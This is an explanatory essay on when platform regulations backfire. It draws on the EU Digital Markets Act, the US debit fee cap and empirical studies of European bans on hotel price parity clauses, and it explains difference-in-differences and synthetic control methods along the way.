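# How Rules for AI Platforms Can Backfire: Evidence from Price Parity Bans and the Digital Markets Act

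## What it means for a platform rule to backfire

A digital platform is a service that connects two or more groups, such as travellers and hotels, and sets the terms on which they deal with each other. Governments write rules for platforms to lower prices, help rival firms compete or protect users. A rule backfires when it worsens the outcome it was meant to improve, though people also use the word more loosely for rules that changed nothing or that worked but had harmful side effects. Lawmakers are now starting to regulate AI platforms, meaning AI assistants and models that other firms build on or reach users through. Few of these rules have applied long enough for anyone to measure the results, but rules for booking sites and search engines have.

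In January 2024 Google removed the clickable map from its search results pages in the European Union to comply with the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law on the conduct of the largest platforms. People searched for Google Maps by name instead. *Is Competition Only One Click Away?* compares EU countries with countries outside the EU and finds that these searches rose by more than 21%. Rival mapping services made no reliable gain.

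### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a government caps the commission that a booking site may charge hotels, aiming to make rooms cheaper for guests. If room prices fall, the cap has its *intended effect*. If they don't measurably change, it has a *null effect*. If the cap raises room prices, it has an *opposite effect*, which social scientists often call a perverse effect. Strictly speaking, "backfire" means only this outcome. A *side effect* is a change in anything other than the target, welcome or not, such as the site spending less on its app or small hotels listing more rooms.

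Side effects can accompany any of the other outcomes, and people go wrong when they mistake them for backfires. The change to Google's map was meant to create an opening for rival services. It had a null effect on that target and a side effect on users, who had to run an extra search. Calling it a backfire would require evidence that it left rivals worse off.

Google and the European Commission, for example, have judged the Digital Markets Act (DMA) by different effects. In *An update on our compliance with the DMA*, Google wrote that its changes, including less functional maps, "have negatively impacted the experience of our European users". The Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), the first official assessment of the law, lists new app stores, new messaging services and users who can now refuse to let a company combine their personal data. The Commission treats friction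 for users as probably temporary and sometimes necessary. Both accounts can be true, because Google is reporting a side effect and the Commission is reporting progress toward the law's goals. Weighing them against each other requires judging how much each matters.

Whether a policy has backfired depends on its goal, which can be in dispute. Sunstein (2022), in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, recounts an argument by the legal scholars Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes about American workplace pensions. Automatic enrolment brings more workers into a pension plan, but the low default contribution of 3% can lead people to save less than they would have chosen to on their own, so total savings may fall. In that case, the policy would have succeeded if its goal was to get more workers saving, but backfired if its goal was to increase total savings.

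Even well-known cases are sometimes put in the wrong category. The idea that safety rules make drivers careless, and so lead to more deaths, is named after the economist Sam Peltzman. But as Sunstein points out, Peltzman himself found that the offsetting behaviour left the rules with no effect.

### How a platform can answer a rule

A platform has two sets of customers. Rysman (2009), in *The Economics of Two-Sided Markets*, gives the example of the PlayStation. Players do not want a console without games, and developers do not want to write games for a console without players. Sony therefore has to attract both, and what it charges one group affects what the other will pay.

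Rochet and Tirole (2005), in *Two-Sided Markets*, made this precise. Let a platform charge the buyer a fee a_B and the seller a fee a_S for each transaction, so that the total is

a = a_B + a_S

The total fee a platform charges the buyer and seller is the price level, and the split between them is the price structure. A market is two-sided if the number of transactions changes when the platform shifts part of the fee from one side to the other while keeping the total the same.

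If a booking site charges a hotel €15 on a €100 room and charges the guest nothing, the hotel keeps €85. If the site instead charges the hotel €10 and the guest €5, and the hotel passes on its saving by cutting the room price to €95, the guest still pays €100 and the hotel still keeps €85. Likewise, it does not matter whether the law collects value-added tax from the shop or the shopper. How the fee is split matters when something stops the price from adjusting. Rochet and Tirole mention websites that cannot collect tiny payments from visitors, and card networks whose contracts forbid shops from charging card users more.

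Where the split does matter, platforms commonly earn little from one group, or even lose money on it, and recover their costs from the other. In Rochet and Tirole's example, American Express charges the merchant for each purchase and the cardholder only a yearly fee. A platform also controls search rankings, default settings, page design and which products it offers. A rule usually covers one or two of these. If it cuts into profit, the platform has a reason to change one the rule doesn't cover. This is why Weyl, an economist who works on platforms, argues that policy aimed at one side must account for how the platform responds on the other.

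Banks adjusted their prices when the United States capped debit card fees. Each time a customer pays by debit card, the shop's bank pays the customer's bank an interchange fee. The Durbin Amendment, part of the Dodd-Frank financial reform, capped that fee, partly to lower retail prices. Manuszak and Wozniak, in *The Impact of Price Controls in Two-Sided Markets*, found that banks under the cap offered fewer free checking accounts and raised monthly fees. Mukharlyamov and Sarin (2025), in *Price regulation in two-sided markets*, found that banks recouped a significant part of their losses from consumers in this way. In a 2022 version of the paper, they add that the cap probably sped up the spread of credit cards with higher fees, which would reduce shops' savings and might eliminate them. These side effects were large enough to interfere with the cap's aim, but they are not evidence that the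 cap raised retail prices.

### The Digital Markets Act in outline

The DMA applies to *gatekeepers*, companies that the Commission has designated as controlling an important route between businesses and users. The act entered into force in November 2022, and the Commission named the first gatekeepers in September 2023. They had six months to comply, so most changes became visible only from March 2024. By April 2026 there were seven gatekeepers: Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Meta and Microsoft. Together they ran 23 designated services, including Google Search and the App Store.

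The law has two main aims. The European Commission defines *contestability* as the ability of other firms to overcome barriers to entry and challenge a gatekeeper on the merits of their products. *Fairness* means correcting an imbalance between the rights and obligations of businesses that depend on a gatekeeper, when that imbalance gives the gatekeeper a disproportionate advantage. Articles 5, 6 and 7 turn these aims into duties. Gatekeepers must ask users before combining their data across services, let them remove pre-installed apps and take their data elsewhere, and give advertisers information on prices and performance. They must also open messaging services and operating systems to outside developers, and they may not favour their own services in search results, which is known as self-preferencing.

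Ordinary competition law mostly deals with conduct case by case, after it happens. The DMA sets duties in advance and lets the gatekeeper decide much of how to comply, which it must explain in a yearly public report. Google could have shown rival maps beside its own or let users pick a preferred map service, but it chose to remove the link to Google Maps. The Commission can open proceedings to specify what a gatekeeper must do, and it can impose fines, as it did on Apple and Meta in April 2025. It also accepts that a gatekeeper's own design choices sometimes cause inconvenience for users.

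In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings under the DMA to specify how Google must open Android to other firms, including AI services. In its review of the DMA, the Commission also said it would assess whether some AI services should count as virtual assistants, a category the law already covers.

### Measuring an effect

Saying that a rule had an effect means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, the *counterfactual*. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so it has to be approximated. In its review, the Commission compares the DMA with pursuing the same results through individual competition cases, and concludes that this would have been slower and more expensive. That may well be right, but the comparison is based on reasoning and doesn't measure the size of the DMA's effect. The review also cites makers of smaller browsers who reported a surge in use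 after the DMA, but these reports don't establish how much use would have grown anyway.

The commonest stand-in is a similar group that the rule did not touch. *Difference-in-differences* compares the change in the two groups:

effect = (regulated after − regulated before) − (unregulated after − unregulated before)

Let hotel prices in a country with a new rule go from 100 to 103, while prices in a country without it go from 100 to 105. Then

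effect = (103 − 100) − (105 − 100) = 3 − 5 = −2

Prices in the regulated country rose by 3, but they would have risen by 5 without the rule, so the rule lowered them by 2. A critic who looked only at that country would conclude that the rule had backfired.

The calculation depends on the *parallel-trends assumption* that, without the rule, the regulated group would have changed by the same amount as the unregulated one. The two groups need not start at the same level. But if the regulated country's prices would have risen by only 2 without the rule, the true effect is 3 − 2 = +1, and what looked like the intended effect is the opposite one. Data cannot prove the assumption because no one can observe what would have happened without the rule. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together before the rule, and the assumption is more believable if they did.

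In practice they use many countries and many dates at once. *Is Competition Only One Click Away?* estimates

ln(Y_it) = α_i + ω_t + γ (EU_i × post_t) + ε_it

where Y_it is the number of searches in country i in week t. The term α_i absorbs whatever is permanently different about a country, ω_t absorbs whatever happened everywhere in a given week, and ε_it is the unexplained remainder. The product EU_i × post_t equals 1 for EU countries after the change and 0 otherwise, so γ is the effect. The logarithm means that the equation compares proportional changes, and this can matter a good deal. Had the unregulated hotels in the example started at 200 and risen to 210, they would still have gone up by 5%, but a comparison in money would put the effect at 3 − 10 = −7.

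To check the trends, the researchers estimated the EU gap separately for each week, including the weeks before the change. When all the comparison countries were included, the gap moved with the seasons even before January 2024, probably because people look up maps more in spring and summer, which fall at opposite times of year in the two hemispheres. European countries outside the EU matched the EU most closely. The researchers also ran a *placebo test*, repeating the comparison on YouTube searches, which a change to maps should not affect.

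The unregulated group must also be unaffected by the rule. This condition was easy to meet for maps because Google had not made similar changes outside the EU. It was harder to meet for debit cards because banks exempt from the cap compete with banks under it and may change their own prices in response. Manuszak and Wozniak had to allow for that spillover.

When no single country is a good match, researchers can build one using *synthetic control*. They take a weighted average of unregulated places and choose the weights so that the average tracks the regulated place before the event. The economists Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced this method in 2003 to estimate the economic cost of terrorism in the Basque Country. Suppose prices before a rule were 100 and then 102 in the regulated country, 96 and 98 in country A, and 108 and 110 in country B. Two thirds of A plus one third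 of B gives 100 and 102. If prices after the rule are 103 in A and 112 in B, the synthetic country's price is 106. If the regulated country's price is 104, the estimated effect is −2. The main reason to trust this estimate is a close match before the rule, so a poor match is a reason to discard it.

An estimate of zero supports the conclusion that a rule had no effect only if the margin of error is small, such as half a percentage point. With a margin of ten points, the rule could still have been a large success or a large backfire.

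### Merton, Hirschman and the burden of proof

The American sociologist Robert Merton wrote the classic account of unintended results, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), which traces them to several sources. People act on too little knowledge, often because they lack the time to find out more. They make mistakes, typically by assuming that what worked before will work again. Sometimes they want the immediate result so much that they do not consider further effects, or they hold a value that seems to require the act whatever its consequences. A public prediction can also change behaviour in a way that stops the prediction from coming true. These sources all concern the person who acts, which for a platform rule is the lawmaker. A rule for a large platform can also have unexpected results because the firm has staff whose job is to work out a response.

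Merton also cautioned that unforeseen results need not be bad, and that it is hard to tell which results an action caused. For instance, it is difficult to say how much of the spread of organised crime was due to Prohibition.

The economist Albert Hirschman asked why people are so quick to claim that a reform has backfired. *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (Hirschman 1988), a lecture that became part of his book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), traces the claim from Edmund Burke on the French Revolution, through the critics of England's Poor Laws, to attacks on the American welfare state in the 1980s. Hirschman identified three stock objections to reform, which critics on the left use too. *Perversity* holds that the reform will worsen the problem, *futility* that it will change nothing, and *jeopardy* that it will endanger some earlier achievement. These correspond roughly to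 an opposite effect, a null effect and a harmful side effect.

Hirschman accepted that perverse effects occur but doubted that they are nearly as common as people claim. More typically, a side effect reduces the benefit but "some positive margin survives". For example, a few drivers may grow careless once they wear seat belts, but total deaths are unlikely to rise. Hirschman had also tested a claim from local accounts that a 1936 Colombian land reform had led landowners to evict the tenants it was meant to help. After going through the historical record, Hirschman concluded that the law had several useful results and did not deserve its bad reputation.

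The argument has limits. A claim that people make too often can still be true in a given case. In a review of research on nudges (such as reminders and default settings), Sunstein found that some worked, some had no effect and some had "boomerang effects". Hirschman also relied on policymakers correcting their mistakes as they repeat a policy, and they have had little time to do that with the DMA.

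In *The Rhetoric of Legal Backfire*, the legal scholar Robert Hillman (2002) argues that lawmakers should be suspicious of backfire claims until someone supports them. A critic who says that a law defeats its own purpose leaves its defenders few benefits to weigh against its costs, unlike a critic who says only that the law is costly. Hillman examines the US Endangered Species Act, among other laws. Landowners who learn that the government is about to protect a species on their land have a reason to destroy its habitat first. This mechanism is plausible, but Hillman found the case that the Act had backfired seriously deficient.

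Claims about AI rules are open to the same objection. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that AI regulation often displaces harm instead of removing it, because firms adapt to the categories in the law. Firms do adapt, as the banks did. But Paz argues mainly from the general properties of complex systems, and Hirschman had already criticised a similar argument that the computer modeller Jay Forrester made in 1971. Displaced harm is a side effect, and a rule backfires only if total harm rises.

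A claim that a rule backfired therefore needs both a counterfactual and a named mechanism. As the Endangered Species Act shows, a mechanism alone is only a reason to look for the effect. A counterfactual alone is also weak, because if hotel prices rise faster in a country with a new rule than in its neighbours, the cause may be a football tournament. A mechanism helps researchers distinguish the rule's effect from other causes because it implies where else the effect should appear. If the fee cap raised the price of American bank accounts, fees should have risen most at the banks under the cap, which researchers can check.

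## How price parity clauses work and what a ban was expected to do

Hotel booking suits that kind of check because economists have worked out in detail how a ban on price parity clauses might succeed or fail. An online travel agency such as Booking.com or Expedia lists hotel rooms and earns a commission on each stay. The hotel normally sets the room price. A price parity clause in its contract with the site limits how far the hotel may undercut that price elsewhere. Lawyers also call this a "best price" or most-favoured-nation clause.

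### What the clauses forbid

A *wide parity clause* forbids a hotel to charge less than its price on the booking site through any other sales channel, including rival booking sites, the hotel's own website, the phone and the reception desk. A *narrow parity clause* applies only to prices on the hotel's own website. A wide clause could cover more than price. HRS, then Germany's leading booking site, required hotels to give it their lowest price, maximum room capacity and best cancellation terms on the internet. From March 2012 it also barred them from offering better terms at the reception desk, according to the Bundeskartellamt's *Online hotel portal HRS's 'best price' clause violates competition law* (2013), a press release from the German competition authority.

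Suppose a hotel wants to keep at least €85 from every booking. Site A takes 15%, so the hotel must post a price P for which

P × (1 − 0.15) = 85, so P = €100

Site B takes 10%, and the same sum gives €94.44. On its own website the hotel pays no commission and could charge €85, if one ignores the cost of running the website and taking payment. The clauses change what guests see:

| Where the guest books | No clause | Narrow clauses | Wide clauses |
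|---|---|---|---|
| Site A (15% commission) | €100 | €100 | €100 |
| Site B (10% commission) | €94.44 | €94.44 | €100 |
| Hotel's own website | €85 | €100 | €100 |
| Phone or reception desk | €85 | €85 | €100 |

Under narrow clauses, the hotel's website may not undercut site A, so it has to show the highest price even though it is one of the hotel's cheapest channels. The hotel can still offer €85 by phone, which matters because many bookings are made offline. Klopack and Pierri (2026), in *Broad and Narrow Price Parity Agreements*, cite a report by ten European competition authorities that put offline bookings at 45% of the total in 2016, booking sites at 41% and direct online bookings at 14%. They also note that Booking.com, Expedia and HRS handled about 90% of bookings made through such sites in Europe, and that Booking.com charged 15% to 20% commission.

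### The case for a ban

Suppose a hotel charges €100 a night on sites A and B, both sites take a 15% commission, and B considers a cut to 10%. Without a parity clause, the hotel lowers its price on B to €94.44 and still keeps €85. B now earns €9.44 on a booking instead of €15, so it needs about 59% more bookings to earn as much as before, and a visibly lower price might bring them. Under a wide clause, the hotel cannot lower the price on B alone. If it leaves the price at €100, B gives up €5 on every booking, and the lower commission gives guests no reason to switch to B.

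Raising commission becomes safer for the same reason. If A raises its commission from 15% to 20%, a hotel without clauses charges €106.25 on A and still €100 on B. A hotel bound by wide clauses must charge the same price on both sites. If half its guests come through each site, it needs to charge 85 / (1 − 0.175) = €103.03 to keep €85 on average. A's higher commission raises the price on B too, so few guests switch from A to B.

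Boik and Corts (2016), in *The Effects of Platform Most-Favored-Nation Clauses on Competition and Entry*, put this into a model. One seller uses two platforms, each charging a fixed fee per sale, and demand on platform i is

q_i = a − b p_i + d p_j

where p_i is the price on that platform and p_j the price on the other. Without clauses, the seller adds half of any fee increase to the price on the platform that raised its fee and leaves the other price alone. With clauses on both platforms, the seller adds only a quarter, but to both prices. Each platform therefore loses fewer sales when it raises its fee. If all costs are zero, the fee that each platform settles on is

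a / (2b − d) without clauses, and 2a / 3(b − d) with them

With the values Boik and Corts use in an illustration (a = 10, b = 4 and d = 3), the clauses raise the fee from 2 to 6.67 and the retail price from 6 to 8.33. Two platforms that openly colluded would choose a fee of 5. The clauses push fees above that level because each platform, when raising its own fee, ignores the sales the other loses. When customers readily leave the market (in this model, when d is less than half of b), fees rise so high that the platforms earn less than they would without the clauses.

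Johnson (2017), in *The Agency Model and MFN Clauses*, likewise finds that parity restrictions raise prices across an industry. Supporters of a ban also argue that wide clauses deter entry, because a basic new site can't win guests by charging hotels a low commission and showing lower prices. Boik and Corts confirm this for entrants that differ a lot from the established sites. A similar entrant may find the market more attractive under the clauses, since it can collect the same high fees.

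Parity clauses also raise prices for people who never use a booking site. If a room's price is the same everywhere, guests have no reason to avoid the channel that costs the hotel more, and the site can spend part of its commission on perks that attract still more guests. The hotel recovers the commission by charging everyone more. *Price Coherence and Excessive Intermediation* (Edelman and Wright, 2015) shows that this leads to inflated retail prices, too much use of intermediaries and too much spending on benefits for buyers.

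This argument assumes, among other things, that hotels obeyed the clauses. *Prohibition of Booking.com's Best Price Clause Increases Price Differentiation*, from the German research institute ZEW, reports that in many cases they did not, and charged less on their direct channel than on the large booking sites. A ban changes little for a hotel that was already ignoring the clause.

*Are price parity clauses necessarily anticompetitive* reviews the research and concludes that the clauses do most harm when hotels cannot credibly threaten to leave a site over its commission, for instance because few guests would follow them to their own websites. Calzada, Manna and Mantovani (2019), in *Platform Price Parity Clauses and Segmentation*, find that the clauses raise commissions but that hotels can bring them back down by leaving some sites. A ban then works partly by letting hotels list on more sites.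 *Platform Price Parity Clauses with Direct Sales* (2018) finds that the clauses can even benefit consumers when hotels also sell directly.

Finally, hotels have to use their new freedom to set different prices on different sites. If a hotel keeps one price everywhere out of habit, a site that cuts its commission looks no cheaper than its rivals, and commissions stay where they were.

### The case against a ban

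Booking sites defend the clauses as protection against *showrooming*. A traveller uses a site's filters, photographs and reviews to choose a hotel, then books on the hotel's own website for €85 instead of €100. The site earns nothing from the booking. If many travellers do this, the site has less reason to invest in its search tools. Comparing hotels then takes more effort, so hotels face less pressure to undercut one another and some travellers may give up. A ban could therefore raise prices instead of lowering them.

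Wang and Wright (2020), in *Search platforms*, include showrooming in their model and still find that parity clauses often harm consumers. A working-paper version shows why. Suppose a traveller values the convenience of booking on the site at €5. Without a clause, the site cannot charge the hotel more than €5, because the hotel would do better to draw the guest away with a lower direct price. At a fee of €5, the room costs €90 on the site and €85 direct, and the traveller is indifferent. If handling a booking costs the site €3, it can stay open without a clause, and a clause only allows it to charge more. If handling a booking costs €8, a €5 fee does not cover the cost, and the site closes without a clause.

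Even in that second situation, a clause may not help travellers. A single site with a clause can raise its fee until travellers gain nothing from searching. When two sites compete, Wang and Wright find that wide clauses are always bad for travellers, because they remove the pressure on fees from both rival sites and hotels' own websites. A narrow clause leaves the pressure from rival sites in place. It can make travellers better off, but only if the sites would otherwise close and they compete hard enough to hold fees down. Showrooming is therefore a reasonable argument for narrow clauses but not for wide ones.

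A fall in the sites' investment is not necessarily a loss, either. In a later model, Wang and Wright (2023), in *Platform Investment and Price Parity Clauses*, find that platforms invest too much under wide clauses and too little under narrow clauses or none. Hahn and Kim (2026), in *Price Parity Clauses and Platform Investments*, find that the clauses can benefit both platforms and consumers, chiefly when much of the value of one platform's investment spills over to others. Strong competition between platforms makes harm to consumers more likely.

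Some newer arguments against a ban don't depend on showrooming. In *Price Parity Clauses and Platform Data Acquisition*, Enache and Rhodes argue that a complete ban may hurt buyers and sellers by changing the data that platforms acquire. *When Prohibiting Platform Parity Agreements Harms Consumers*, a study by Bisceglia, Padilla and Piccolo funded by the travel-technology company Amadeus, finds a clear gain to consumers from parity only where intermediaries buy at wholesale and resell. Hotels mostly set their own prices on booking sites, so that result doesn't apply to them.

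The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, found that Booking.com strengthened its position in Germany after losing its parity clauses, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. This suggests that booking sites can survive without the clauses, though Booking.com might have grown faster with them.

### How the rules changed

Germany acted first. On 20 December 2013, the Bundeskartellamt ordered HRS to delete its "best price" clause by 1 March 2014, and the Düsseldorf Higher Regional Court rejected the company's appeal on 9 January 2015 (Bundeskartellamt, *HRS's 'best price' clauses violate German and European competition law*, 2015).

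The French, Italian and Swedish authorities objected to wide clauses but accepted narrow ones as a safeguard against free-riding. In July 2015 Booking.com switched to narrow clauses across Europe, and Expedia did the same in some countries. Several parliaments thought this was not enough. The French National Assembly voted on 9 July 2015 to ban both kinds, effective 8 August. Austria followed in 2016 and Italy in August 2017, and Belgium's ban took effect in July 2018.

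The German authority also rejected the compromise, and in December 2015 it told Booking.com to remove its narrow clause by 31 January 2016. The Bundeskartellamt's *Narrow 'best price' clauses of Booking also anticompetitive* explains that a hotel has little incentive to cut its price on one booking site if it must keep a higher price on its own website. The Düsseldorf court annulled the order in June 2019. It held that narrow clauses were necessary to stop hotels from disloyally diverting customers whom the site had found, as the Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2019) reports. Germany's highest civil court restored the ban on 18 May 2021, according to the Bundeskartellamt's *Federal Court of Justice confirms illegality of Booking.com's "narrow price parity clauses"* (2021).

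EU law followed on 13 May 2024, when the European Commission designated Booking.com a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act (*Commission designates Booking as a gatekeeper*, 2024). Fortune (2024) reported that the company had six months to comply. Article 5(3) of the act bars a gatekeeper from preventing businesses from offering different prices on other sites or through their own online sales channels, which rules out both kinds of clause. The duty does not bind Expedia, because Booking is the only hotel booking company among the gatekeepers.

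Booking.com asked an Amsterdam court to declare its clauses valid, and that court referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Online accommodation reservation platforms* (2024), decided on 19 September 2024, the Court held that neither wide nor narrow clauses are, in principle, "ancillary restraints", which are restrictions that escape the ban on anticompetitive agreements because a legitimate service cannot operate without them. The Court accepted that narrow clauses are meant to address free-riding but did not consider them objectively necessary to keep a booking site economically viable. In Wang and Wright's model, the case for narrow clauses also depends on whether the site needs them to stay viable. The ruling removed one defence of the clauses, but the Amsterdam court still had to decide the dispute.

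### What each argument predicts

Europe made two changes, first from wide to narrow clauses and then from narrow clauses to none. Supporters of a full ban expected little from the first change, for the reason the Bundeskartellamt gave, while defenders of narrow clauses expected it to restore competition between sites without exposing them to showrooming. Supporters of a full ban expected the second change to increase competition, while defenders of narrow clauses expected it to expose sites to showrooming. The table shows the direction each argument implies for a narrow-only rule compared with wide clauses, and for a full ban compared with narrow clauses.

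| Outcome | Narrow-only rule, if supporters of a full ban are right | Narrow-only rule, if defenders of narrow clauses are right | Full ban, if its supporters are right | Full ban, if defenders of narrow clauses are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room price | Little change | Falls | Falls, most of all on hotels' websites | Falls on hotels' websites, then may rise as searching gets harder |
| Commission | Little change | Falls | Falls | Falls, possibly below the sites' costs |
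| Occupancy | Little change | Rises | Rises | Flat or falls |
| Channel shares | Little change | Guests move to cheaper sites and to phone bookings | Guests move to hotels' websites | Guests move to hotels' websites |

Supporters and critics of a full ban both expect it to move guests to hotels' own websites, so a shift in channel shares cannot show who is right. Lower prices are also ambiguous, because hotels cut prices when fewer guests come. Occupancy is a better test. If commissions fall and searching stays as easy as before, lower prices should raise occupancy. If prices fall but occupancy does not rise, one possible reason is that travellers now find it harder to search, as Klopack and Pierri point out. The ban may also have no measurable effect, if hotels were already ignoring the clauses or keep their prices uniform afterwards.

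The timing of the rule changes also affects which countries researchers can use to test these predictions. France had narrow clauses for only about a month before its full ban. In Germany, different sites were under different rules between 2014 and 2016, which Klopack and Pierri call a mixed regime. Italy kept narrow clauses for about two years and Belgium for three, long enough for researchers to study each change separately.

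## What changed in hotel prices and bookings after the bans

After Europe restricted price parity clauses, one research team found that hotels cut prices by up to 4%, another found that online prices hardly moved, and a third found a cut that shrank within a year. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which prices the teams could see and which hotels they used for comparison. No team found that a ban measurably raised room prices.

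### Prices and occupancy in the big cities

Klopack and Pierri have the widest coverage. They use daily figures that hotels in 13 European and 7 American cities reported to STR, an industry data company, from 2012 to 2018. They measure price as the average that guests paid for a room, however they booked it. For each rule change, they removed each city's usual weekly and seasonal pattern, then built a synthetic control from cities the change did not affect.

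Their estimates appear below with 95% margins of error. Where the margin is larger than the estimate, the true effect could be zero.

| Rule change | Room price | Occupancy (percentage points) | Revenue per room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, mixed rules from March 2014 | −1.3% ± 1.0 | +1.2 ± 1.0 | +0.5% ± 1.8 |
| EU, wide to narrow clauses, July 2015 | −1.6% ± 1.4 | +0.8 ± 1.0 | +0.2% ± 2.2 |
| France (Paris only), full ban, August 2015 | −0.8% ± 2.9 | −2.0 ± 1.0 | −3.8% ± 2.7 |
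| Austria (Vienna), full ban, November 2016 | −4.0% ± 3.3 | +0.1 ± 1.2 | −3.3% ± 3.7 |
| Italy (Milan and Rome), full ban, August 2017 | −2.9% ± 2.0 | −0.6 ± 1.6 | −4.8% ± 2.9 |
| Belgium (Brussels), full ban, July 2018 | +0.3% ± 2.2 | +1.8 ± 1.8 | +2.4% ± 3.5 |

Restricting wide clauses cut prices by about 1.5%, or €1.50 on a €100 room. The four full bans were compared mostly with cities where narrow clauses remained, so those estimates show roughly what a full ban added. Full bans cut prices by a further 3% to 4% in Vienna, Milan and Rome, but had no measurable additional effect in Paris or Brussels. The Brussels estimate is weak evidence about the lasting effect because it covers only the five months between the ban and the end of the data, while price cuts across the full bans taken together built up over the first year.

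The evidence that occupancy rose after the narrower rule is weaker than the evidence that prices fell. Klopack and Pierri chose the synthetic control's weights separately for each outcome, to match that outcome as closely as possible before the rule change. When they reused the weights from the price estimate, the German gain in occupancy shrank from 1.2 points to 0.2 and the EU-wide gain vanished. Using separate weights is defensible, but the occupancy gain is tentative because it depends on that choice.

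### Which bookings became cheaper

*The Price Effects of Prohibiting Price Parity Clauses* (Ma, Mantovani and colleagues, 2026) uses sales data separated by channel to show which channel became cheaper, which an average over all bookings would hide. The data are monthly and cover 166 hotels belonging to three large international groups from June 2014 to May 2017. France had banned all parity clauses, while the six comparison countries still allowed narrow ones. The researchers used a technique called matrix completion, which draws on patterns in the whole set of hotels, to estimate what French hotels would have charged without the ban.

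Relative to that estimate, French prices fell by 1.4% on booking sites and 1.8% on the hotels' own websites, but neither fall is statistically significant. Prices for bookings by phone, by email or at the reception desk fell by a statistically significant 5.3%. The booking sites' share of room nights dropped by about 2 percentage points, while the share booked by phone, by email or at the desk rose by 4.6 points. The total number of nights sold did not change measurably.

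Guests and discounts both moved to the telephone, which is surprising because narrow clauses already let hotels in the other six countries give discounts by phone. The French law added the freedom to undercut booking sites on the hotel's own website, but prices there barely moved. Ma and colleagues suggest that hotels feared a booking site would push them down its rankings if it found a lower price online. They also suggest that publicity around the French law prompted more guests to call and ask for a better rate. Google searches for the law surged, while Booking.com's switch to narrow clauses attracted almost none. The researchers accept that other explanations would fit as well.

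Two further results are consistent with hotels fearing lower rankings. French hotels that had sold less than a fifth of their rooms through booking sites cut phone and desk prices by 6.9%, while those that relied on the sites more cut them by 2.9%, a change not statistically distinguishable from zero. Hotels also seem to have used perks to compete on their own websites. The share of website bookings that included breakfast rose by 5 percentage points, and so did the share made by loyalty members.

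The French group is small, however. Ma and colleagues left Paris out of their main estimates because of the terrorist attacks there in November 2015, which left 14 French hotels against 143 elsewhere. In what they call a thought experiment, they also scaled their result up to all French hotels with three to five stars, multiplying the price cut by the number of nights sold. They estimated that guests saved between €180 million and €217 million in 21 months, around half a percent of what French hotels earned in that time.

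In *Price Parity Clauses for Hotel Room Booking* (2022, published in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2023), Ennis, Ivaldi and Lagos studied how the narrower rule affected prices on hotels' own websites. They compared EU hotels with hotels outside the EU, using bookings at several hotel chains for every Tuesday of 2014 and 2016, about 1.6 million bookings a year. They measured how often a hotel's own website was cheaper than the booking sites by a set margin, such as 5%. This became more likely at mid-level and luxury hotels in the EU, by 8 to 21 percentage points depending on the margin and the method, but less likely at budget hotels, by 3 to 11 points.

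Narrow clauses barred public discounts on a hotel's own website but allowed members' rates. These figures include loyalty discounts, which is probably how hotel websites could become cheaper under the narrower rule. Ennis and colleagues found that France and Germany, which went further, mostly saw no larger gains, except mainly for mid-level hotels in Germany. They concluded that most of the effect came from the narrower rule.

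The measure cannot distinguish a hotel cutting its website price from one raising its Booking.com price, because both make the website relatively cheaper. The result therefore shows that hotels used their freedom to charge different prices, but not whether guests paid less.

*Online Platform Price Parity Clauses* (Mantovani, Piga and Reggiani, 2021) uses the prices that hotels posted on Booking.com in Corsica, where the French ban applied, and in neighbouring Sardinia, where narrow clauses remained. Corsican prices fell by 2.6% within a few weeks of the law, but a year later the fall was only 1.6%. Prices at three-star hotels, however, were about 12% lower a year after the law, which the researchers value at €11 million to €13 million for those hotels' guests. They suggest that the general effect faded because hotels found it hard to renegotiate with Booking.com, which had also introduced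 new practices in response to the law.

There is little evidence on commissions, which the bans were supposed to lower. Detailed figures from one hotel group in Ma and colleagues' sample show that the commission it paid fell by 4.4% in France in 2016 and by 3.4% in the comparison countries. These are percentages of the commission, so a 15% rate would have dropped to about 14.3% in France and 14.5% in the comparison countries. An earlier draft of their paper also cites a 2020 Bundeskartellamt inquiry, which found that removing narrow clauses in Germany had not brought the expected cut in commissions.

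### Why the estimates differ

The biggest difference is between posted and transacted prices. For example, a hotel might charge the same price everywhere and sell 46% of its room nights by phone, by email or at the desk, which is the average share in Ma and colleagues' sample. If it cuts the price of those bookings by 5.3% and leaves its online prices alone, researchers who collect prices from Booking.com will find no change, while those who average over all bookings will find a fall of 2.4% (0.46 × 5.3%).

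The average price guests pay can fall even when no hotel has cut a price. If five guests in every hundred switch from a €100 room on a booking site to the same room at €90 by phone, the average guest pays 50 cents less. Part of the fall that Klopack and Pierri measured may come from guests changing channels. If so, those guests did save money, but the size of the fall does not show how much hotels cut their prices.

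Ma et al. and Ennis et al. studied only chains, which have well-known websites and can bargain with booking sites. Independent hotels can also offer discounts by phone, but they tend to depend more on booking sites, and among the French chain hotels, the less dependent ones cut prices most. The results for chains therefore probably overstate how much small independent hotels responded to the bans.

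The two studies also used different comparison groups. Ennis and colleagues used hotels outside the EU, where almost no country had restricted the clauses, so their estimates for France and Germany include everything that changed after 2014. Ma and colleagues used countries that had just moved to narrow clauses, so their estimates isolate what the French ban added. The results are compatible because hotels' own websites may have become relatively cheaper after the narrower rule, as Ennis and colleagues found, without the full ban adding much, as Ma and colleagues found.

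Two of the teams also published early drafts, which show how much estimates of the same law's effects can vary. *Vertical contracting and price parity agreements* (Klopack and Pierri, 2016) estimated that prices fell by about 9% in Germany and about 15% across Europe. It compared eight European cities with seven American ones, using data that ended on 5 September 2015, nine weeks after the switch to narrow clauses. It held occupancy constant when estimating prices, whereas the 2026 paper treats occupancy as something the rule might change. The comparison also involved different currencies, and one version of the European estimate was no longer statistically significant when the researchers measured prices in dollars.

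The 2026 paper repeats the comparison with American cities, using more European cities and data up to October 2016. It estimates a fall of 0.1% across the EU, plus or minus 2.7 percentage points, while the synthetic control gives 1.6%. For Germany, where other European cities replaced the American ones as the comparison group, the estimate dropped from 9% to between 1% and 2%. Anyone who used the 2016 draft to decide whether to copy the rule would have expected an effect several times too large.

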